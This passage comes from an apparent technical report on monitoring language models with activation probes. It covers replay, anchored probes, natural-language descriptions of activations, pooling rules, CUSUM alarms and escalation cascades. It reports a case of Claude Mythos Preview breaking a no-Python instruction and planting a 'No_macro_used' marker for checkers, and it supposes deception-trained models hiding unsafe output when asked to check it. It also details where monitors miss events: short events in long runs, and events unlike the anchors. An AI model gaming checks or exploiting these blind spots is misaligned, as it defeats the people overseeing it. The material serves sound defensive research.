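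For the remaining method, prompted probing, the researchers appended a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and ran both through the model. They then trained a linear probe on the activation just before the model would have answered. They suspect that the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole text at that point.

Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labelled examples. With more examples, the sparse autoencoder probes did about as well, and both usually beat the plain probe. Asking GPT-4o directly was a strong baseline, but any of the probes could beat it with enough training data, and the probes were much better at detecting wrong answers. Combining the methods improved results only slightly.

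The results on unfamiliar text were less favourable to sparse autoencoders. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages. They also made a similar split between conversations and other text. At equal accuracy on familiar text, sparse autoencoder probes did worse than plain probes on unfamiliar text in two of four comparisons. Prompted probes matched or beat plain probes in all four.

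Two other 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, were more negative. According to Tillman and Mossing, both found that sparse autoencoder probes rarely beat the best alternative across a wide range of datasets, and that they generalised worse.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of plain probe. Tillman and Mossing compared a sparse autoencoder probe that used every token with a plain probe that used only the last token, an approach that did poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' study. Tillman and Mossing also tried the highest and average values of raw activations, which didn't help, but they didn't try an attention probe, which the two negative studies found useful. Some of the apparent benefit of sparse autoencoders could therefore come from better pooling. Results also depend on the task. On film reviews, where the last token seems to contain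 most of the evidence, taking the highest value of each feature hurt accuracy when there were few training examples.

A plain probe with good pooling is the better default for accuracy. Features are worth storing mainly because they take up 1/64 of the space of the full activation and a reviewer can look up what many of them represent.

### Recomputing activations from the text

In a standard language model, the activation at each position depends only on the weights and the tokens up to that position, so replaying the stored tokens can recover the activations for every token in one pass. The pass can stop at the layer the probe uses, so a probe on layer 31 of 80 needs about 39% of the computation of a full pass.

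A full replay of a 1,000-token conversation on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about a third of a second on one chip. If a monitor flags 10,000 conversations a day, replaying them takes about one chip-hour. Storing one layer's activations for all traffic takes 164 TB.

Replay also allows prompted probing, which stored activations can't support because the activations it needs don't exist until someone adds a question. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as also putting it at the start, so several questions can share one pass over the conversation. With a 1,000-token conversation and 20 questions of 50 tokens each, the model processes 2,000 tokens, compared with about 21,000 if it reran the conversation for each question.

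If a model is asked to check its own output, and its training rewarded deception, it might respond to the question by covering up unsafe output. A plain probe on the original run cannot trigger this response because it adds no question.

Replay also may not reproduce the original activations exactly. Computers round the result of each operation, so the same calculation in a different order can give slightly different numbers. A server generates a response one token at a time but processes all the tokens together during replay, perhaps on a different chip. The differences should usually be small because the text is fixed, but a score near the threshold could cross it. An operator can check by saving the original activations for a small sample of traffic and comparing them with the replayed ones.

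Missing text is a more serious problem. The model's input may have included hidden instructions from the developer, reasoning text, tool results, and markers that separate messages. If the log leaves any of this out, the recomputed activations at every later position will be wrong. An outside auditor who has only the visible conversation lacks the hidden text and usually the weights too.

The operator must also keep the weights of every model version that produced the logs, along with any settings that affect the activations. At 2 bytes per parameter, one version of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, about as much as the activations from all its layers for 107,000 tokens. Archiving old versions is therefore a small expense for a large service.

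Replaying text through a different model is much less reliable. The table gives AUROCs for the monitors that Guan and colleagues tested on responses from Qwen2.5-32B and two smaller models. For the probes, they replayed the smaller models' responses through Qwen2.5-32B.

| Monitor | Qwen2.5-32B's own responses | Responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
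| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

The text monitors also got worse, so the new responses were probably harder to classify, but most of the probes declined more. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, the mean probe's recall fell from 89.6% on the larger model's own responses to 18.2% on those from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Qwen3-4B, the text monitors were still more accurate than the probes, even though the replayed text included the model's hidden reasoning and the text monitors did not receive it.

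This experiment does not show how well replay works with a model's own weights, which should reproduce nearly the same activations. Replay through another model can still help block harmful responses. Guan and colleagues used it on a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had weakened after further training on harmless data. Replacing flagged responses with refusals cut the attack success rate from 50% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. But in a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen3Guard did at least as well with less compute.

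### Distances to anchor examples

Stored activations and probes can't be reused with a new model, even if its activations have the same number of entries, because entries in the same position have unrelated meanings in the two models. Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid this problem by recording how similar each activation is to the activations from a fixed set of examples, called anchors (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*).

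They run the same anchor texts through every model. For each text x, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x), and then calculate its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor aᵢ:

dᵢ = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Using 300 anchors produces 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model. The researchers trained linear probes on these numbers, using 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety. A probe trained on one model can then score another model that has processed the same anchors, without new labels.

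Storing 600 distances at 2 bytes each takes 1.2 KB per token. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the distances would replace 1.3 MB of activations per token from all 80 layers, and calculating them would add about 0.6% to the model's own compute. In the safety tests, Bakker and Louizos averaged the distances over all the tokens in a response, which would reduce storage to 1.2 KB for the whole response.

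The table gives AUROCs for ordinary probes, for anchored probes on the model they were trained on, and for anchored probes transferred from another model. The researchers chose which probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other models for which they had labels.

| Task | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
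| Unsafe responses to Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct answer on TruthfulQA, two choices | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct answer on MMLU, two choices | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

On a single model, replacing thousands of activation values with a few hundred distances reduced accuracy very little. Transferring probes between models was less reliable. Transferred probes for BeaverTails scored 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575 on three newer models from other developers, though these estimates are rough because those models gave few unsafe responses. On mathematics, a probe transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the distances contained useful information that the transferred probe failed to use. An operator without labels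 for the new model could not detect this failure directly. Recall at a 10% false positive rate also fell more than AUROC did.

Anchored probes are more promising for updates to the same model. In a test with two Qwen models, anchored probes kept more of their accuracy than ordinary probes did after fine-tuning and quantisation.

The choice of anchors matters because an event unlike any of them may barely change the distances. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the dataset, probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on Toxic-chat, while probes trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on BeaverTails. The Toxic-chat conversations were also farther from the BeaverTails anchors than the BeaverTails conversations were from the Toxic-chat anchors. The record is therefore best suited to events that resemble those its designers anticipated.

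### Descriptions in words

An English description of an activation would be easier to search than a list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models to produce such descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this method as replacing the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English.

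The method uses two networks that start as copies of the monitored model. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. To give both networks a reasonable start, the researchers first train them on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

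1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

The descriptions captured about 30 to 40% of the variance after the initial training and 60 to 80% at the end, so they still miss 20 to 40% of it.

One published description of a single token in a poem is about 1,400 characters long, or 1.4 KB. That is less than a tenth of the size of an activation with 8,192 entries, but more than five times the size of 64 features. Compute is the larger constraint, because a verbaliser as large as the monitored model has to generate about 350 tokens to describe one, which takes roughly 350 times the compute used for the original token. With a 1% compute limit, an operator could describe about one token in 35,000.

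Training also takes compute. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 500 rounds of reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter model. If each round covered 256 activations with eight descriptions each, the verbaliser wrote about a million descriptions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that developers can reuse a trained pair on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model they tested.

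Descriptions of activations are useful because they can reveal things the model never wrote down. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros or Python scripts, but it used Python anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value True. Its written reasoning did not mention anyone checking the work, while the descriptions of its activations referred to a marker meant for "potential checkers". A text monitor might have noticed the variable but would have had to guess why the model added it.

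Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. The Decoder reports that general topics are right about 64% of the time, and specific details such as quotations and numbers only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, but checking for this requires generating several descriptions.

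Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the two networks could learn to use wording as a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that this consistently happened in an artificial setting where the researchers knew what each activation contained, although a publicly released verbaliser passed the paper's check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

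An operator who can replay a conversation does not need to produce descriptions in advance. They can wait until another monitor flags the conversation, then recompute the activations at a few important tokens and generate descriptions from them. The operator can treat these descriptions as leads to check by other means.

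## How are events found in a running stream of scores?

A probe that runs on every token produces a stream of scores, and the operator needs a rule for when those scores should raise an alarm. The same rule may have to cover both one-line questions and agent runs of 100,000 tokens, in which even very rare errors add up. The rule also has to suit the type of event, because a single dangerous command and a slow drift in an agent's behaviour produce very different patterns of scores.

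### How false alarms add up

Suppose a probe wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. A harmless run of 100,000 tokens then contains 10 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless text of n tokens raises at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the false positive rate per token. At 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% for a 1,000-token conversation, and only one 100,000-token run in 22,000 would finish without a false alarm.

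To flag 1% of harmless 100,000-token runs, the operator needs a per-token false-positive rate of 1 in 10 million. If harmless scores are normally distributed, the threshold has to rise from 3.7 standard deviations to 5.2, and recall for a one-token event of strength 5 falls from 90% to 42%. The higher threshold flags only about one in 10,000 harmless 1,000-token conversations, so an operator who uses a single threshold for all traffic flags harmless long runs about 100 times as often as harmless short conversations.

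Real errors tend to cluster, so the ten false alarms might all come from one passage about picking locks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that without independence, the share of harmless texts flagged can be anything from p up to n × p. An operator therefore can't predict from the per-token rate alone how many runs will raise an alarm. Even with only ten checks of an agent per task, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per check and independent errors flags about 40% of harmless tasks.

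### Which events each pooling rule finds

A pooling rule turns the token scores into one score for the text. In the formulas below, s_t is the score of token t, h_t is its activation, T is the number of tokens, w is the length of a window, and q is a second set of learned weights.

| Rule | Score for the text | Finds | Dilutes or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T | Evidence spread over the whole text | A short event in a long text |
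| Last token | s_T | Evidence still present in the final activation | Everything else |
| Maximum | max s_t | One very suspicious token | Weak evidence spread over many tokens |
| Maximum of rolling means | max (s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t) / w | An event about w tokens long | Much shorter events, and much longer but weaker ones |
| Attention | Σ a_t s_t, where a_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ_j e^(q·h_j) | Events whose tokens receive large weights | The same events among enough other tokens |

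The differences are large in long texts. The next table gives recall for three events in a 100,000-token run, with thresholds that flag 1% of harmless runs. It assumes independent, normally distributed scores and a 40-token window.

| Event | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token shifted by 8 standard deviations | 1% | 99.7% | 1% |
| 40 consecutive tokens shifted by 2 | 2% | 4% | over 99.99% |
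| Every token shifted by 0.1 | over 99.99% | 2% | 16% |

Each rule is almost perfect for one kind of event and nearly useless for at least one other. An operator who expects all three kinds can run several rules on the same per-token scores, but each rule adds its own false alarms.

McKenzie and colleagues got good results with mean and attention pooling on texts of at most 4,000 tokens. The two maximum rules came close to these results only on the doctor-patient dialogues, perhaps because the stakes there depend on particular words.

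Attention pooling can ignore irrelevant tokens only up to a point, because its weights have to add up to 1. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each receive 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they have 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token text, but 0.3% in a million-token text.

### Probes for million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 texts, almost all short. For the long test prompts, they surrounded harmful and harmless requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

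The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The attention probe missed 10% and 88%. Taking the maximum instead prevents dilution, and the researchers' MultiMax design does this with several sets of weights, called heads:

score = Σ_k max_t (v_k · y_t)

Here y_t is the activation of token t after a small two-layer network transforms it, and v_k holds the weights of head k. Extra harmless text can't lower this score, but it makes an accidentally high maximum more likely. When the researchers trained an attention probe and replaced its weighted average with this maximum, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

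Their preferred probe takes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. The weights in each window add up to 1, so text outside the window cannot dilute the evidence. Averaging also makes one odd token less likely to cause an alarm.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
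|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
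| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also ended up with one based on maximums.

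Training on long texts also fixes the attention probe, but training then took 22 times the resources. For a model with the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up 16 GB, so the activations for a few thousand texts of that length will not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. A probe with a better pooling rule was nearly as accurate after training only on short texts.

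The preferred probe flagged about 10 of the 812 harmless long prompts, which together contain more than 700 million tokens. This is a very low rate per token, although most of those tokens were ordinary code. The probe also flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts, which would still mean 70,000 false alarms a day on the service with 10 million conversations.

It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Pooling can't help when the token scores are low. In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had lower overall errors than a variant of this probe, although the researchers write at one point that the variant outperforms all the language models they tested. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, and the researchers also pair it with a language model that checks uncertain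 cases.

These probes can run as the text arrives. Attention pooling seems to require the whole text, but the monitor only has to keep the weighted average so far, A, and the sum of the unnormalised weights, Z. For each new token it computes

Z ← Z + e^(q·h)

A ← A + (e^(q·h) / Z) × (s − A)

and then discards the activation. For rolling means it also keeps the last few tokens' scores and weights. Memory use therefore stays constant however long the text becomes. Kramár and colleagues classified only prompts, however, and did not test whether a probe could flag a response partway through.

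### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Rolling means work best when the window is about as long as the event, which an operator seldom knows in advance. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that needs no fixed window. It keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here x_t is the latest score, p₀ is the distribution of harmless scores, and p₁ is the distribution once an event has begun. The total starts at zero. Each score raises it if the score is more likely under p₁ than under p₀, and lowers it if less likely. The total can't go below zero, so a long harmless stretch can't lower it far enough to hide a later event. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

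If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and an event raises their mean from 0 to δ, the logarithm equals δ(x_t − δ/2). For δ = 0.5, each token adds 0.5x_t − 0.125. Starting from zero, a score of 1.2 raises the total to 0.475, and a score of −0.6 lowers it to 0.05. A score of −0.4 would take the total below zero, so it resets to 0, and a score of 0.9 then raises it to 0.325. Apart from resets, the total falls by an average of 0.125 per harmless token and rises by an average of 0.125 per event token.

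A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but takes longer to reach after an event begins. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives the standard approximation for this tradeoff:

delay ≈ ln γ / D

where γ is the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms. D is the average evidence from each event token, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and equals δ²/2 in this example. For large γ, no method that sees only past scores can have a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay at the same false alarm rate.

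With a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and one false alarm per million tokens, the delay is 13.8 / 0.125, or about 110 tokens. A standard refinement of the formula gives about 86. A monitor that tested each token separately would need a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations for the same false alarm rate, and would take about 95,000 tokens on average to detect the event.

| Shift in standard deviations | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 tokens | Per million tokens | Per 100 million tokens |
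|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,800 | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 110 | 150 |
| 1 | 18 | 28 | 37 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only 37 tokens to the delay for a shift of 0.5, while halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. A better probe therefore shortens the delay much more than a looser threshold does. Even at one false alarm per million tokens, the service with 10 billion tokens a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

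CUSUM will usually miss an event that is much shorter than the detection delay. For example, a shift of 0.5 that lasts 40 tokens raises the total by 5 on average, far below a threshold of 13.8.

The method can also estimate when an event began, by finding when the total was last at zero before the alarm. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this to locate text that attackers append to prompts to get round a model's refusals. It applies CUSUM to entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token. Its main experiments subtract nothing from each standardised entropy, so the total does not tend to fall on harmless text. That may work for prompts of limited length, but a long run would eventually produce a false alarm.

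### Token scores are not independent

The classical theory assumes that scores before the change are independent and come from a single distribution, as *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) explains. Token scores violate both assumptions. Each activation depends on earlier tokens, and neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same sentence and subject, so high scores tend to come in groups.

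Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further token. The variance of a long sum is then three times what it would be if the scores were independent. By a rough calculation, a threshold meant to allow one false alarm per million tokens would allow one every few thousand. Restoring the intended rate would mean roughly tripling the threshold, which would also roughly triple the delay.

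Differences between harmless conversations can be even more damaging. In the example with δ = 0.5, the total drifts upward whenever scores average more than 0.25. If a harmless conversation about computer security averages 0.3, each token adds slightly to the CUSUM total on average, which eventually raises an alarm. If the averages of harmless conversations vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, about one in ten is above 0.25, and nearly all of those would cause false alarms if they went on long enough.

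An operator should therefore set the threshold by measuring false alarms on real harmless runs. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a detector for faulty text generation. Its token scores depend partly on how the current entropy compares with recent entropy, so they aren't independent and the method's theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over.

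In Itkin's experiments, detectors fell far short of the theoretical limit. He tried to detect when a model starts to hallucinate, meaning it makes claims its source text does not support. He used 2,700 responses, 943 of them with hallucinations, and gave each detector 33 measurements per token, taken from the text and the model's output probabilities. With one false alarm per 100 harmless tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens.

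The best detectors, small recurrent networks that carry information from one token to the next, took 11 to 13 tokens to detect a hallucination. A linear classifier that scored each token separately took 31, and a CUSUM based on normal distributions took 41 because those distributions fitted the measurements poorly. These delays include only the hallucinations that the detectors caught, less than a third of the total. When the missed ones were included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens, although the average hallucination lasted only about 11.

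A non-linear classifier that scored tokens separately took 18 tokens, so most of the improvement over the linear one came from better scores, and only about a quarter came from accumulating evidence over time. The allowed false alarm rate was also very high, since one per 100 tokens would mean 1,000 in a 100,000-token run.

### Stopping a response partway through

Streaming moderation means checking a response as the model writes it, so the operator can stop it before the user has seen all of it. Li and Xue (2026), in *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*, built a probe into vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The probe reads layer 21 of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its training labels came from a guard model, a text monitor trained to recognise unsafe content.

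The system combines recent token scores into a running score and then applies a trigger rule. Li and Xue's recommended settings stop the response only after 20 threshold crossings, so a single odd token can't stop it. They recorded the scores for each test collection, replayed them through about 20,000 combinations of settings, and kept the best.

The probe reached an F1 of 0.90 on the researchers' own Chinese safety data, where it stopped about 92% of unsafe responses within the first 20% of their tokens. Its F1 was 0.75 and 0.79 on two public collections. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each collection and measured agreement with the guard model instead of with people.

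They also ran a fairer test on 1,000 responses with human labels, half of them unsafe. The guard models reached an F1 of about 0.85. At its default threshold, the probe caught only 35% of unsafe responses, with a precision of 93%. A threshold tuned to this test raised recall to 79% but lowered precision to 80%. These figures imply false positive rates of about 3% at the default threshold and 20% at the tuned one. On the example service, even the default threshold would stop more than 200,000 harmless responses a day.

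The probe adds about 0.1 milliseconds to a response, compared with around half a second for a guard model that reads the finished text. Checking every second token hardly changed the F1 score, while checking every fifth lowered it by 2 to 6 percentage points. When the probe checked only every hundredth token, recall fell to between 19% and 27%, because most unsafe passages were too short to include a checked token.

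Text monitors can also work on partial responses if developers train them for it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor with labels for both tokens and whole responses. It reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.95 after reading 18% of a response on average. Monitors trained only on complete responses do worse on partial ones, as Guan and colleagues' fine-tuned text monitor did.

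An alarm raised after reading 18% of a response may still be late, because the harm may have been in the first sentence. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured when alarms occurred relative to the token where a failure began. They studied responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. This is not a safety event, but it has a clear starting point. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set raised an alarm.

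AUROC was almost useless for finding probes that warn early. Every response stuck in a loop reached the maximum length, so a rule that checked only for that length scored nearly perfectly, even though it could never give an early warning. For one model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the failure as the probe at the worst layer.

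On two models, the probes the researchers chose typically raised their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, but on the third they typically raised it after the repetition began. An operator who wants early warnings should therefore select probes by when they raise an alarm, which requires test data with the start of each event marked.

### From a good score to a useful alarm

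Gao examined whether monitors with a high AUROC also work as alarms once an operator has fixed a limit on false alarms. In Gao's procedure, the operator first decides what counts as one case, such as a request or a whole agent task. The operator then records the highest score in each harmless case of a calibration set and sets the threshold from these maximums rather than from per-token error rates. This accounts for how false alarms accumulate and for correlation between tokens, provided that the cases are independent and resemble later traffic.

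By the 3/n rule, the method needs about 60 harmless cases to confirm with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5%, and about 3,000 to confirm a limit of 0.1%. These counts apply only if the threshold is at least as high as the largest score in the calibration set. Each agent run counts as one case, even if it contains a hundred thousand tokens.

Gao applied this to four tasks. On high-stakes conversations, a monitor combining a probe with a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.957. Its recall was 64% with a 5% limit on the false positive rate and 74% with a 10% limit. With only 69 harmless cases for calibration, the threshold for the 5% limit was stricter than necessary, and the actual false positive rate was 0.7%. A similar monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had an AUROC of 0.935 and recall of 72% and 78% at the same limits. In both tasks, adding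 the probe clearly improved recall at the 5% limit.

The results were much worse when the monitor had to predict whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in tool output it had just read. Gao ran each case ten times, and the agent followed the instruction at least once in 38 cases. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual runs, but with the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases.

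A last-token probe detected 5% of them, and 53% with the 10% limit, but its actual false positive rate with that limit was 18.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so the test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks. The fourth task, controlling a website, had only 23 harmless cases for calibration, too few to set a threshold for either limit.

This is a small study with a 7-billion-parameter agent, and counting ten attempts as one case makes false alarms more likely than for a single attempt. But its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% are already far too high for rare events on a busy service. The AUROC was good on all four tasks, but only two had usable alarms, which could select cases for a second check.

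Training a probe specifically for low false positive rates may help. When Gao tried this in an exploratory test on the refusal task, recall with the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell, although AUROC dropped from 0.934 to 0.918. A probe trained for the 5% limit had lower recall than the original, 57% compared with 72%.

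## Which cases should go to a more expensive check?

An alarm that is too unreliable to act on can still be good enough to select cases for a slower and more accurate monitor. In the simplest cascade, a probe scores everything and a text monitor reads only the cases that the probe escalates. This can cut monitoring compute by a factor of ten or more, and the combination sometimes makes fewer mistakes than the text monitor alone. But the text monitor can't catch a problem that the probe fails to escalate.

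### What a cascade costs and what it loses

Let c₁ and c₂ be the compute that the probe and the text monitor would each need to check all traffic, as shares of the monitored model's own inference compute. If the probe escalates a share e of cases, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose running the text monitor on every case would use 10% of inference compute, which is roughly right for an 8-billion-parameter monitor alongside a 70-billion-parameter model. If the probe escalates 5% of cases, the text monitor uses 0.05 × 10% = 0.5% on average. The probe's own compute is too small to matter.

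The recall of the cascade is

recall = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of events that the probe escalates and r₂ is the share of those that the text monitor flags. With r₁ = 90% and r₂ = 95%, recall is 85.5%. On the example service with 100 events a day, the text monitor never sees ten of them. Even a perfect text monitor would raise recall only to 90%.

Escalating more cases misses fewer events but uses more compute. The next table assumes that probe scores are normally distributed and that events score, on average, 2 or 3 standard deviations higher than harmless cases. These gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.98, close to those of McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe and Guan and colleagues' mean probe.

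| Share of traffic escalated | Cost of a 10% text monitor | Events escalated, gap of 2 | Events escalated, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 37% | 75% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 64% | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 76% | 96% |
| 20% | 2% | 88% | 98% |
| 50% | 5% | 98% | 99.9% |

With a 1% compute limit, the operator can escalate 10% of traffic to the text monitor. At that rate, the weaker probe fails to escalate almost a quarter of events, while the stronger one misses about 4%. Improving the probe therefore helps more here than improving the text monitor.

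The compute formula holds only if escalated cases are of average length. If they are four times as long as average, 5% of cases contain 20% of the tokens, and the text monitor uses 2% of inference compute instead of 0.5%. Suspicious agent runs could easily be longer than ordinary conversations, so an operator should budget by tokens rather than by cases.

False alarms are harder to predict than recall. Suppose the text monitor would flag 0.1% of harmless conversations if it ran on all of them, or about 10,000 a day on the example service. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, only 5% of those conversations would reach it, leaving 500 false alarms a day. But if it made mistakes only on conversations that the probe also escalated, all 10,000 would remain. The real number is probably in between, since a harmless question about explosives can easily trigger both monitors. An operator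 has to measure the text monitor's false positive rate on escalated traffic, because the rate on ordinary traffic could be far lower.

### Choosing what to escalate

With a fixed budget, the operator wants to escalate the cases that are most likely to be events. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best way to rank them is by the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

Here x is the result of the cheap check, p₁(x) is how often events produce that result, and p₀(x) is how often harmless cases do. The operator escalates every case for which Λ(x) exceeds a cutoff k. Among all rules with the same false positive rate, this one has the highest recall. Events are so rare that limiting false positives is practically the same as limiting the share of traffic escalated.

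To see why, suppose someone replaces a few of the escalated cases with cases from below the cutoff that contain the same amount of harmless traffic. The dropped cases contained at least k units of events per unit of harmless traffic, and the replacements contain at most k, so the swap can't raise recall.

CUSUM adds up the logarithm of this ratio. If scores are normally distributed and an event shifts them by δ standard deviations, the logarithm for a score x is δ(x − δ/2). This rises with x, so the operator can simply escalate the highest scores. With δ = 2, a score of 3 gives Λ = e⁴, or about 55. If one conversation in 100,000 is an event, about one in 1,800 with that score is, which makes the case worth escalating even though it is almost certainly harmless.

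The highest scores are not always the most suspicious. A probe for cyberattacks might give extremely high scores to harmless questions from professional security testers, and only moderately high scores to most real attackers, because they try to be discreet. An operator can check for this by counting the labelled cases in each range of scores. A range that contains 8% of events and 0.1% of harmless cases has a likelihood ratio of 80, while a range that contains 3% of events and 0.2% of harmless cases has a ratio of 15, so the first range is more suspicious even if its scores are lower.

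The rule also applies to several low-compute checks combined. If a probe score has a likelihood ratio of 12, a keyword has a ratio of 5, and the two are independent, the combined ratio is 60. When cases differ in length, the operator should divide each ratio by the compute needed to read the case. A 100,000-token log needs at least 100 times the likelihood ratio of a 1,000-token conversation to get the same priority, unless an event in the log would do more harm.

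All of this requires knowing how events score. For a kind of misuse that nobody has seen, p₁ is a guess, and if the guess is wrong, the ranking can be wrong too.

### When uncertain cases are the right ones to send

The Neyman–Pearson rule escalates the most suspicious cases, which makes sense if the text monitor has to confirm every alarm. If the probe can settle some cases alone, escalation is useful only where the text monitor is likely to improve the decision. The operator then sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Cases below the lower threshold count as harmless, cases above the upper one as events, and only those in between go to the text monitor.

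This can be more accurate than sending everything to the text monitor, as an invented example with 1,000 cases shows.

| | Cases | Probe's errors | Text monitor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe is confident | 900 | 5 | 18 |
| Probe is uncertain | 100 | 30 | 10 |

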